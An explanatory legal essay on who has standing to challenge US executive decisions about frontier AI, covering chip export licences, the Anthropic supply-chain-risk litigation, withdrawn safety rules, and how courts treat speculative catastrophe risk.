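# Who Has Standing to Contest Executive Decisions on Frontier AI

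## The decisions at issue and what a court asks first

In the United States, the executive branch (the President and the departments and agencies under the President) makes most of the government's decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the chips and services used to build them. Officials decide which AI chips may be exported, whose models the government buys and which safety rules stay in force. Anyone who thinks such a decision is unlawful can try to challenge it in federal court. But the judge has to settle preliminary questions about the challenger and the claim before ruling on the decision itself, and a case can end at that stage.

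On 4 March 2026 the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, notified Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that the company was a supply-chain risk. That designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it bars the supplier from covered contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts five days later, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case record from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It won in one court in August and lost in the other in September.

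Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took the other course and did not sue. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their China sales in exchange for export licences (Fortune, 2025). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Congress has forbidden fees for export licences, so Nvidia had an argument against the deal. Its representative said, "We follow rules the US government sets" (Combs, 2025).

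### Four kinds of decision

Export licensing is the most formal of the four. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A refusal burdens the exporter, a grant relieves it, and some decisions do a little of both. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to ship Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It then began judging applications case by case, provided that a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The testing requirement burdens Nvidia, but on balance the change plainly relieves it.

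In procurement the government acts as a customer, and choosing one supplier's model over another's is an ordinary commercial decision. Excluding a supplier is more serious. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the head of an agency can stop it from contracting with a supplier and can also stop the agency's other contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. The difference is important in Anthropic's California case, where nobody disputed that the Department of War could choose its AI vendor, and the company was contesting measures that went much further.

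Withdrawing a safety rule, or leaving a safeguard voluntary when officials could have made it binding, spares firms an obligation. Neither decision orders anyone to do anything. Any burden falls on people outside the industry, as a risk of harm.

Informal arrangements are deals, announcements and instructions that officials make without first going through the usual legal procedure. They can impose burdens, grant relief, or do both. The chip payments did both, since Nvidia had to pay and in return could sell. Tom's Hardware reported that days after the announcement the White House was still working out whether the deal was legal. The administration formalized a 25 percent version only in January 2026, as an import tariff. By contrast, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which was only a burden.

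The legal form of a decision is a poor guide to who will want to challenge it, because a licence, a purchase or a social media post can each restrict a firm or free it from restrictions. Most of the analysis below depends on whether a decision restricts a firm or frees it.

### The questions, in order

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies", so they have no general power to correct the government. Courts have interpreted those words to require standing, which means a plaintiff must show an injury that the challenged act caused and that a court can remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated Justice Antonin Scalia's blunter version, "What's it to you?", in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

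The court asks whether the plaintiff has suffered an injury that is real, affects the plaintiff personally, and has already happened or is likely to happen soon. Suppose a city tows a woman's car under a parking rule that she thinks is illegal. She has standing to contest the rule because she has lost the use of her car and has to pay to get it back. A neighbour who has no car but also thinks the rule is illegal has no standing, even if the rule is illegal.

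A court asks whether the government's act caused the plaintiff's injury, a link lawyers call traceability. The link is easy to see when a café loses its customers because the city has closed the street. If the customers had already left for a cheaper café around the corner, the closure did not cause the loss. Cases are harder when the act hurts the plaintiff only through other people's choices. The plaintiff then has to show that those people will probably react in a predictable way, and a court will not accept guesses.

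A court also asks whether a favourable ruling would be likely to remedy the injury, which is called redressability. If the café owner asks a court to cancel a rival's permit, but the rival holds a second valid permit for the same premises, winning would change nothing. In most cases, a plaintiff who proves causation also establishes redressability, because stopping the act stops the harm.

Those three questions make up standing, and they are about the plaintiff. The next question, reviewability, is whether a statute or doctrine lets a court examine the government's act at all, even for someone with an undoubted injury. For example, drivers might be able to contest a parking fine only before a traffic tribunal, and only within thirty days. A driver who goes to an ordinary court, or files on day forty, has still lost the money, but no judge will hear the complaint. FASCSA works similarly. In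 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), one of Anthropic's two cases, the D.C. Circuit explained that a supplier has 60 days from notice of its exclusion to petition that court, and that the statute closes off every other route to review.

Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the usual way to challenge a federal agency's decision is to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA tells courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's legal powers or skips a legally required procedure. If the National Park Service refuses a man a permit to run a campsite and gives no reason, for example, he can ask a judge under the APA to throw out the refusal. Congress has largely taken this route away for export licences. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that ECRA still allows two narrower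 kinds of claim, one that BIS has broken a specific and clear prohibition in the statute and one that it has violated the Constitution. The first is an ultra vires claim, a claim outside the APA that an official acted beyond any legal power.

The APA normally also requires final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A health inspector's remark that a restaurant will probably fail its inspection is not final action, but a letter ordering the restaurant to close is. Informal actions can also be final. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth's social media order to contractors was final. Government lawyers had argued that he could not have meant it literally, since he had no authority to give such an order. The judge replied, in effect, that this reasoning would make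 the least authorised actions the hardest to challenge. Yet she found no final action at five other agencies that had taken steps to drop Claude, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had finished deciding.

Last, a court asks whether the dispute is of a kind that courts will decide at all, which is called justiciability. A judge will not tell a homeowner whether a fence that she may build some day would be legal, because there is no dispute yet. In 1793 the Supreme Court likewise declined to give George Washington a legal opinion that he had requested. FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements* lists standing itself as one of four justiciability doctrines. The others deal with disputes that come too early, disputes that are already over, and questions that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. The last of these is the most likely to matter when the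 government pleads national security.

Judges do not always take the questions in this order, and a failure on any one usually ends the case.

### Who finds it easy to sue

A firm that a decision restricts is an obvious plaintiff, but people whom a permissive decision puts at risk usually are not. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this distinction in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). If the plaintiff is "himself an object of the action", there is ordinarily little doubt about injury, cause or remedy, but "much more is needed" if the injury comes from how the government regulates, or fails to regulate, someone else.

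The reason is the chain of causation. When the government tells Anthropic's customers to stop dealing with it, one official act produces the loss. A licence to export AI chips leads to injury only if the buyer trains a model on them and someone then puts that model to a harmful use. People who are not parties to the case make both choices. Even if the danger is real, the plaintiff would struggle to tie it to the licence or to show that it threatens her in particular.

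The justices held firmly to this in the 2024 case. The Food and Drug Administration had relaxed its conditions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. Doctors who opposed abortion, and who neither prescribed nor used the drug, sued, arguing in part that looser rules would send them more patients with complications. The Court ruled unanimously against them. It reasoned that if an agency raises a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, an emergency room doctor cannot sue on the ground that more crash victims may arrive, and that firefighters cannot sue over a weaker building code.

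*Does Any Party Have Standing to Challenge FDA Drug Approvals?* (Dorf on Law, 2024) recounts that Justice Clarence Thomas opened the oral argument by asking the government's lawyer roughly whether anyone could contest a decision that loosens a rule. The Court eventually said it was not clear that nobody else could sue. Even if nobody could, it added, that would be no reason to let these plaintiffs sue, because the Constitution leaves some questions to elections and to Congress.

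A decent argument for that position is that if every citizen who believed the government was breaking the law could sue, judges would end up supervising the whole executive branch. The drawback is that there may be nobody to enforce a legal limit on officials' power to relax a rule, whereas the same officials would be sued within days if they broke a limit on their power to impose restrictions.

The asymmetry has exceptions. Courts have long accepted that regulating a business too lightly can injure its competitors, suppliers or customers, and a company can have competitor standing when it loses business because the government helped a rival. A company that is losing sales may therefore challenge a permissive decision on AI. Its complaint will be about the sales, and it may not object to the danger that worries others.

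### Standing and motive

A party with standing must also have a motive to sue, which here means that it expects to be better off for suing after accounting for legal fees, delay and the lost goodwill of officials it will need again. Judges do not rule on motive, because a case that nobody wants to bring never comes before them.

The chip payments show that a party with standing may not want to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies that sell the chips might have no interest in suing, since a government that could no longer collect its share might refuse the licences. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he did not expect Nvidia and AMD to go to court over a deal to which they had "agreed". Dong thinks the Chinese buyers have a straightforward case for standing, because the charge may raise the price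 they pay, but she thinks it highly unlikely that they would sue, since they would rather pay extra and get the chips.

| | Has a motive to sue | Has no motive to sue |
|---|---|---|
| **Has standing** | Somebody sues, and the court can go on to the remaining questions | A court could hear the case, but nobody files it |
| **Has no standing** | Somebody sues, and the court dismisses the case without ruling on the decision | Nobody sues, and a court would dismiss the case if they did |

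One decision can affect thousands of people in different boxes, but a challenge needs only one person or firm in the top left, with both standing and the will to sue. If that box is empty, the remedy depends on the reason. If the people who care lack standing, Congress can sometimes help by changing who may sue, within the limits of Article III. If those with standing do not care, or are better off keeping quiet, a more generous standing rule will not make them file. The Supreme Court does not regard their silence as a defect. It said in the mifepristone case that one purpose of standing is to protect the "autonomy" of those most directly affected to decide whether and how to challenge an act.

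People who want to contest a decision but lack standing can file an amicus brief to inform the judges, though only in a lawsuit that someone else has brought. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed amicus briefs in Anthropic's appeal. The Congressional Research Service observes that if nobody with standing challenges the chip payments, Congress's response may settle, for practical purposes, whether the executive branch has the power to demand them.

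## Standing when the harm is a risk

People who fear the consequences of a decision on AI often want to sue but lack standing, because the harm has not happened and may never happen. American courts do sometimes let people sue over a future injury. Judges have differed widely on how likely the injury must be, and this matters a great deal for challenges to decisions on AI.

### Injuries without a date

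Federal agencies have to consult the Secretary of the Interior before they fund a project that may threaten an endangered species. In *Lujan*, wildlife groups challenged the Secretary's rule that this duty did not apply in foreign countries. To prove injury, the groups relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt in 1986 and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards near a site that American aid was helping to develop. When a lawyer asked Skilbred when she would return, she mentioned the civil war and said it would not be next year. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, though he admitted that it might seem trivial to make the women buy airline tickets.

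The worry is that a court that acts too early may decide a case in which nobody would ever have been hurt. The justices were strictest about injuries that have no date and that depend partly on what the plaintiff does next. A person who fears an AI catastrophe does not have to travel anywhere to be exposed, so her injury does not depend on her next actions, but she cannot name a date for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court has described how likely a future injury must be in different ways. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case, it required harm that was "certainly impending", while in the mifepristone case it required an injury that was likely to occur soon. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but not, by itself, a claim for damages. This distinction helps most people who contest an AI decision, because they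 want to stop it.

A plaintiff needs more proof as the case goes on. At the start of an ordinary lawsuit, the judge accepts general allegations of injury. If the government later asks for judgment without a trial, the plaintiff has to produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. A suit over AI risk could therefore survive the early stage and fail later, when someone has to give a sworn estimate of how likely the harm is.

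The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in *Lujan* toward plaintiffs who challenge skipped procedures. If an agency licenses a dam without the legally required environmental study, a person who lives next to the site can sue, even if she cannot show that the study would have changed the decision and the dam is years from completion. People at the other end of the country cannot, because the dam threatens nothing of theirs. This probably helps less with AI than it seems to, because even if an agency broke the law by dropping a safety rule without asking for public comment, the plaintiff must still be someone whom the rule protected from a concrete harm.

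### Harm that passes through other people

Whether a future harm occurs usually depends on what other people do in the meantime, so imminence overlaps with traceability. In the mifepristone case, the U.S. Supreme Court described two ways a causal chain can fail. A link may be speculative because nobody can predict how third parties will react, or the chain may be too long ("attenuated") even if every step is predictable.

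The doctors lost on both grounds. They had no evidence of extra patients or higher insurance costs, and the Court thought the causal chain too long in any case. They also argued that they might have to complete abortions against their consciences. The government agreed that this would be a real injury, but federal law lets doctors refuse, so the FDA's decision could not cause it. A hospital that expected to treat the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have much the same problem with the causal chain, even if it had good evidence that attacks were coming.

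The medical associations that sued alongside the doctors argued separately that they had standing because they had diverted resources from their other work to pay for their own studies of the drug, petition the FDA and run public education campaigns. The Court replied that a group "cannot spend its way into standing", since otherwise any organisation could challenge any policy by spending a dollar against it. The associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing group sued a landlord who gave its black employees false information about vacant flats. The justices distinguished that case because the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the group's counselling service.

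This makes standing harder to establish for most AI safety organisations, which do research and advocacy. If the government stops requiring developers to test their models and a non-profit pays for tests itself, its spending closely resembles the associations' spending on their studies. An organisation would have a better claim if it ran a service for clients and could show that the government's act had disrupted that service.

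Businesses can establish standing more easily. In the Supreme Court case *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), producers of petrol and ethanol sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for approving California regulations that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles. Because the regulations bound carmakers, the fuel producers had to show what carmakers would do if the producers won. California argued that demand for electric cars had grown so much that carmakers would change nothing, and a lower court dismissed the case for lack of evidence to the contrary.

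The justices reversed by seven votes to two. They held that judges may draw commonsense inferences about how a market will behave, and that even one extra dollar of revenue would be enough redress. California itself had estimated that the regulations would cut demand for petrol by more than $10 billion in 2030, and the Court was sceptical of officials who touted a rule's effects and then told a court that it had none. The Court also declined to require the fuel producers to obtain sworn statements from carmakers, because a regulated firm may not want to antagonise its regulator.

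That last point could matter a good deal in AI cases, where the firms that know most about a decision's effects also depend on the government for licences and contracts. The Court's scepticism about officials may also help. Suppose an agency adopts a testing rule after finding that it will prevent cyberattacks, and a later administration withdraws it. A challenger could quote the agency's findings as evidence that the rule made a difference, but she would still need to show that the attacks threaten her.

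Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the Court had refused to apply the same theory for less powerful plaintiffs, and that the case would feed a perception that "moneyed interests" have an easier time in court. Her objection has some merit, but the facts did favor the fuel producers, because their injury was lost sales and the regulations were meant to reduce the use of their product. The law firm Skadden notes in *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) that the limits remain unresolved for parties further removed from a regulation, and advises them to put evidence of its impact on them in the record.

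### Counting small risks

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, has had to decide how small a risk can be and still support standing. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, letting through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. An international treaty had banned it with exceptions, and the environmental group thought the EPA's exceptions were too generous. Its expert estimated that the 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption the EPA allowed would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts.

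The judges first dismissed the case, because they found the risk to the group's members in any one year trivial. They changed their minds on rehearing. The EPA's own expert, who had built the model that both sides used, told them that annual figures were not practical and that lifetime risk was the better measure. Over a lifetime, a person's chance of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 on an industry estimate and 1 in 129,000 on the EPA's. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer, and they held that this was enough for standing. (The group then lost on the merits.)

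The risk was the same in both rulings, but the judges measured it over different periods. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 1 in 15 million a year. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether courts should quantify the risk at all, and noted that appeals courts disagreed about whether any demonstrable increase in a health risk is enough for standing.

Ten months later, a different D.C. Circuit panel was much less receptive in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Congress had ordered a warning system for underinflated tyres after a series of fatal blowouts, and the consumer group Public Citizen thought the resulting standard was too weak. It argued that a stricter standard would prevent crash injuries to several hundred Americans a year, including some of its 130,000 members. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote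 the Supreme Court's opinions in the mifepristone and fuel cases, reasoned that each member's claim had to be sufficient by itself, so combining 130,000 remote claims did not help.

Under the court's test, the agency's act must substantially increase the risk of harm to an individual, and the total risk after that increase must also be substantial. Kavanaugh gave no numbers, but he called for "a very strict understanding" of "substantial." He added that he would have dismissed the case on the Supreme Court's precedents alone, and that he was asking Public Citizen for more evidence only because of the ozone ruling and an older one about forest fires. The group had put its estimates in its briefs, without support from the agency's record or an expert's sworn statement.

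The following January, the D.C. Circuit (2008) considered the new evidence but found that the group lacked standing, according to a summary by the law reporter ELR, *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Safety Admin* (2008).

The strict test keeps almost everyone from suing, which they could otherwise do because nearly every regulation leaves some risk that a stricter one would have removed. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2006 the judges let a large membership make up for a small individual risk, and in 2007 Kavanaugh treated that as a mistake. Sturkie and Logan (2011) examine how the court's analysis varied with the nature of the case in four cases from this period. An AI plaintiff could not be sure which approach the court would apply.

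### One catastrophe for everyone

By the industry's figure in the ozone case, each person's chance of harm (p) is 1 in 200,000. In a hypothetical group of 500,000 members (N), the expected number of victims is N × p, or 2.5. If the members' risks are independent, the chance that at least one is harmed is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 92 percent. The group cannot say which members will fall ill, but it can be fairly confident that at least one will.

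Now let p be the chance of a single catastrophe that harms every member at once. Either all 500,000 members are victims or none are. The expected number of victims is still 2.5, but the chance that there is any victim is 1 in 200,000, whatever the group's size.

| | Separate risks | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given member suffers harm | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number of victims among 500,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
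| Chance of at least one victim | About 92 percent | 1 in 200,000 |

A group that fears an AI catastrophe therefore cannot argue, as the plaintiff in the ozone case successfully did, that two to four of its members will be hurt. This makes no difference under the 2007 approach, because membership did not help there anyway. Under either approach, the suit depends on the risk to a single person.

Some people who worry about AI think the risk is much higher than 1 in 200,000. If the chance of a lethal catastrophe within a plaintiff's lifetime were 5 percent, her risk would be 10,000 times the one the judges accepted in 2006, and she could sue alone instead of needing half a million others. It would be hard to prove the 5 percent, and then to prove how much of it comes from the decision she is challenging.

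In the ozone case both sides relied on the same model, and in the tyre case there were crashes to count. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out a rate, and researchers' estimates of the risk run from far below 1 percent to more than half. Any of these researchers could sign a sworn statement, but a judge who has to exclude "conjectural" injuries would probably find most such statements conjectural, at least until the experts come closer to agreeing. More ordinary harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, leave records, so a plaintiff could put numbers on them more easily.

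Showing that the decision itself adds substantially to the risk may be even harder. Suppose a court accepted that the total risk was 5 percent and that one shipment of chips raised it to 5.001 percent. The increase is 1 in 100,000, twice the figure in the ozone case. But it is also one five-thousandth of the risk the plaintiff already faced, and she would have to persuade a judge to call it substantial. On Kavanaugh's strict reading, she would probably fail.

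The risk can also depend on other people's choices. In the ozone case, the steps between the EPA allowing production and the harm were mostly chemical. In the tyre case, the D.C. Circuit wanted Public Citizen to show a substantial probability that carmakers would do no more than the minimum, that drivers would not check their tyres unprompted, and that they would heed the warning light. For a chip licence the list is longer. The buyer must use the chips to train a dangerous model, must have been unable to get similar computing power elsewhere, and must fail to take adequate precautions, and then somebody must misuse the model or lose control of it. If each of these four conditions had a 50 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 6 percent.

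If a plaintiff challenges the withdrawal of a safety rule, the government could argue that responsible developers will keep their safeguards voluntarily. The plaintiff's best reply, drawing on the fuel case, is that precautions take money and time, and it is commonsense economics that firms in a race will cut them when the law allows. I find that persuasive, but it connects the withdrawal only to weaker precautions. The plaintiff would still have to establish most of the causal chain leading to a catastrophe.

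Kavanaugh wrote that drivers who could not sue in advance could claim damages under state law after a crash, and that Congress could question the agency or cut its budget. Damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the company responsible could not pay after a large enough disaster, and after the worst kind nobody would be left to make a claim. Congressional oversight would still be available, and judges who take a narrow view of their role would rest their argument on it.

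### When the harm is everybody's

A harm to everyone can still give someone standing, though the cases on generalised grievances can be read otherwise. A generalised grievance is a complaint that the government is breaking the law, made by someone whom the breach affects no differently from anyone else. In *Lujan* the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed examples, including a taxpayer who wanted the CIA to publish its spending. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, but the Court held that a plaintiff still needed an injury.

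These plaintiffs lose because their injury is abstract, not because many people share it. In the same opinion the Court distinguished mass frauds and mass accidents, in which many people suffer concrete injuries, and Kennedy wrote that it does not matter how many people an act has injured if it injures the plaintiff personally. The D.C. Circuit followed this in the tyre case and quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's example that two victims with burnt arms have different arms. By the same reasoning, death in an AI catastrophe would be a concrete and personal injury to each person who died, even if everyone died.

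A plaintiff might try to avoid the question of imminence by arguing that the extra risk is itself an injury she is suffering now. Kavanaugh rejected that argument because he thought a bare risk was abstract, and because everyone in the population receives "the same dose" of it, which again raises the problem of the generalised grievance. So she has to name the death as her injury and show that it is imminent.

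Judge David Sentelle, on the same panel, would have gone further. He doubted that a group could ever sue over an increased risk that the whole public shared equally, and thought such risks should be left to Congress. The majority did not adopt that position. If it became the law, the risk of a catastrophe that threatened everyone equally could never be enough for standing, even if the probability were 5 or 50 percent.

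### What a judge could order

A plaintiff who met these requirements would still have to show that winning would help. In *Lujan*, four justices thought the wildlife groups failed this test too. The agencies that paid for the foreign projects were not parties to the case, and American aid covered less than 10 percent of the cost of the Sri Lankan one, so the work might have gone ahead without it. A plaintiff contesting a decision on frontier AI faces a similar objection, because an American judge can set aside a licence or restore a rule but has no power over developers in other countries.

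Partial redress can be enough for standing. One dollar would have satisfied the Court in the fuel case, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) it accepted that a state could sue for measures that would slow global warming but not stop it. Private plaintiffs in climate cases have had less success, and their suits are the closest precedents for a suit over AI catastrophe.

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels, and asked for an order requiring it to plan a phase-out of emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that some of them had suffered concrete injuries and had enough evidence of causation to go to trial. It dismissed the case, two to one, on redressability. The majority doubted that the order would do enough about a global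 problem, and held that in any event a judge had no power to design and supervise a national energy policy. In dissent, Judge Josephine Staton compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences against an approaching asteroid.

*Lighthiser v. Trump* was an attempt at a narrower case. Another group of young people asked a federal court in Montana to block three 2025 executive orders that promoted fossil fuels. After two days of testimony, Judge Dana Christensen found strong evidence that climate change was harming the plaintiffs and that the orders would make it worse. He still dismissed the suit in October 2025, because enforcing an injunction would have required him to examine a great many agency decisions made under the orders, and because he considered himself bound by *Juliana*. The plaintiffs appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

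Someone who sued over the risk of AI catastrophe would face the same dilemma. She could ask a judge to cancel one licence or reinstate one rule, which courts do routinely, but that may change the risk too little to count. Challenging the government's whole approach to AI might affect the risk enough, but the judge would probably tell her, as Christensen told the plaintiffs in his case, that the remedy was beyond a court's power.

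## Limits on review that bind even an injured plaintiff

Nvidia would have little difficulty proving an injury if BIS refused it an export licence, as would an AI developer that the Department of War had excluded. But other legal rules may keep a judge from deciding whether the officials broke the law. Congress wrote some of these rules and could repeal them. Judges derived the others from the Constitution or from their own view of what courts are competent to decide.

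### Decisions left to an agency's discretion

The APA does not allow review of a decision that is "committed to agency discretion by law". In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the FDA to stop those states from using certain drugs for lethal injections. The FDA had never approved the drugs for that purpose, but it declined to act. The Supreme Court held that no court could review the refusal, because the statute gave judges no meaningful standard for deciding when the FDA had to enforce it.

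The justices compared the agency to a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges. An agency must choose which violations to pursue with its limited staff, and it coerces nobody by declining to act. The justices therefore presumed that courts cannot review a refusal to enforce. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that Congress specified when the agency must act. The Court left open whether a plaintiff could also sue an agency that wrongly believes it has no power to act, or one that has in effect abandoned a duty Congress gave it.

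However, a court can review the repeal of a regulation much as it would review a new regulation. An official who wants to relax a rule on AI can therefore reduce the risk of a lawsuit by leaving the rule in place and no longer enforcing it. A challenger would then have to prove something close to abandonment, and a few dropped investigations would probably not be enough.

The exclusion can cover action as well as inaction. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an electronics technician after he told the agency that he was gay. A statute let the Director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. Because that wording made the Director's own opinion the test, the Supreme Court saw no way for a judge to review the decision, short of letting lawyers cross-examine the Director about his views.

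Doe could still bring his constitutional claims. The justices would not read a statute as barring courts from hearing such claims unless Congress had clearly intended that, partly because such a statute might itself be unconstitutional. This is probably the most useful exception for anyone contesting a decision on AI. Dong relies on it for her claim that the chip payments are a tax Congress never authorised.

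### Orders the President gives personally

The APA covers the acts of agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act because Congress had not mentioned him in it. Massachusetts had sued after it lost a House seat to Washington because the Commerce Department assigned federal employees serving overseas, most of them in the military, to their home states in the 1990 census. The Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final agency action, because the President could still have ordered changes before sending the figures to Congress.

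Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that officials had violated the base-closure statute. President George H. W. Bush had made the final decision by approving the list of closures, so again there was no final agency action. The plaintiffs also argued that a President who exceeds his statutory authority thereby violates the Constitution. The Court rejected this argument because it would let plaintiffs avoid *Franklin* by recasting any statutory claim as a constitutional one. It added that when Congress leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts cannot review how he exercises it.

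A President therefore has some control over whether a decision on AI is reviewable, because he can sign it himself. President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and nobody could have challenged the revocation under the APA. The chip charge combines agency and presidential action, since BIS wrote the new licensing policy and President Trump imposed the 25 percent tariff by proclamation.

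Plaintiffs get round this by suing the officials who carry out the order. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the President to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service discusses the ruling in its analysis of the chip charge. The dispute there was about whether Congress had granted the power at all. It is much harder to sue over how officials used a power that Congress plainly had granted, as Specter tried to do.

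In its California case, Anthropic argued that President Trump had exceeded his powers by telling every federal agency to stop using Claude. The judge, citing *Dalton*, rejected that claim. But she also found that the directive punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and she could act on those findings by ordering the agencies not to carry it out, without making the President a defendant.

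In 2026 another judge, Indira Talwani in Massachusetts, went further. According to the newsletter Executive Functions, she declared two sections of an executive order on elections void, as both ultra vires and unconstitutional, and enjoined the President as well as the agencies. Courts rarely issue orders against a President personally, so a plaintiff in an AI case would do better to name the officials.

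### Statutes that remove or redirect review

Congress can also take review away directly. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the functions that officials exercise under ECRA from most of the APA, with two narrow exceptions concerning civil penalties. The APA therefore does not require BIS to take public comment on a new rule about AI chips, and a company cannot use the APA to have the rule struck down as arbitrary.

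A plaintiff who claims that a decision violated a statute has to fall back on an ultra vires claim, whose modern form comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). In that case, the federal labour board had put professional and non-professional employees into one bargaining unit without holding the vote of the professionals that Congress had expressly required. The professionals had no statutory route to court, but the Supreme Court let them sue because the board had used a power that Congress had specifically withheld.

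In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, applied these limits to export controls. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the company used forced labour and added it to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Changji denied the finding. It also argued that Congress had told the department to list foreign parties for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses.

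Under the test Katsas applied, a plaintiff must show that any bar on review is implied rather than express, that no other procedure for review exists, and that the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". ECRA expressly excludes the APA, but that removes only one kind of review, so Katsas went on to look for a prohibition and found none. ECRA also lets the department take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, as long as no law prohibits it, and protecting human rights is one of the statute's stated purposes. The lawyers had argued that a list of permitted reasons implies that other reasons are forbidden. Katsas answered that such an inference can settle a close case but does not amount to a clear prohibition.

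Katsas narrowed the claim in other ways that would affect a case about AI chips. The test already favours officials, and courts defer to them even more when a statute concerns foreign policy or national security. Courts hearing this kind of claim do not check the department's findings of fact or the quality of its explanation, so Changji could not use it to contest the evidence of forced labour. Katsas also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim. The testing requirement for H200 chips is in a BIS regulation, so even a plaintiff with undoubted standing might have no claim if BIS licensed an untested shipment.

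The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) left even less room for review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas, and under the relevant statute only a "party" to the commission's proceeding could challenge the decision in court. Texas had only submitted comments. Fasken, a local landowner, had asked to join the proceeding, but the commission refused, and Fasken lost a separate lawsuit over that refusal. The justices held, six to three, that neither was a party and that they could not get around this requirement by calling the licence ultra vires. The majority quoted the D.C. Circuit's description of such a claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to limit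 ultra vires challenges to executive action more widely.

The majority also said that a plaintiff cannot bring an ultra vires claim if Congress has provided an adequate route to court or barred every other one. A supplier that misses FASCSA's 60-day deadline probably has no fallback, since that statute bars other routes. A chip exporter can still bring an ultra vires claim, because ECRA provides no route for contesting a licensing decision and bars only claims under the APA. However, the claim can succeed only against a violation as plain as charging a licence fee that ECRA forbids.

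The Arms Export Control Act, which covers military goods, bars judicial review more narrowly than ECRA does, but more absolutely. Once the President or an authorised official has designated an item as a defence article in the regulations, no court may review the designation. Today's commercial AI chips come under ECRA, but the bar would matter if the State Department added, say, certain military AI models to its munitions list. A developer could still argue that its model did not fit the listed description, as a riflescope exporter successfully did in 2009 before the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court.

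### Political questions

A court will also refuse to decide a question that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. The usual test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which voters complained that Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts for some sixty years. The Supreme Court held that it could hear the case, and Justice William Brennan listed six signs of a political question. The two that have mattered most since are that the Constitution's text assigns the issue to another branch and that judges have no workable standard for resolving it. Brennan also warned that not every case touching foreign relations is beyond the courts.

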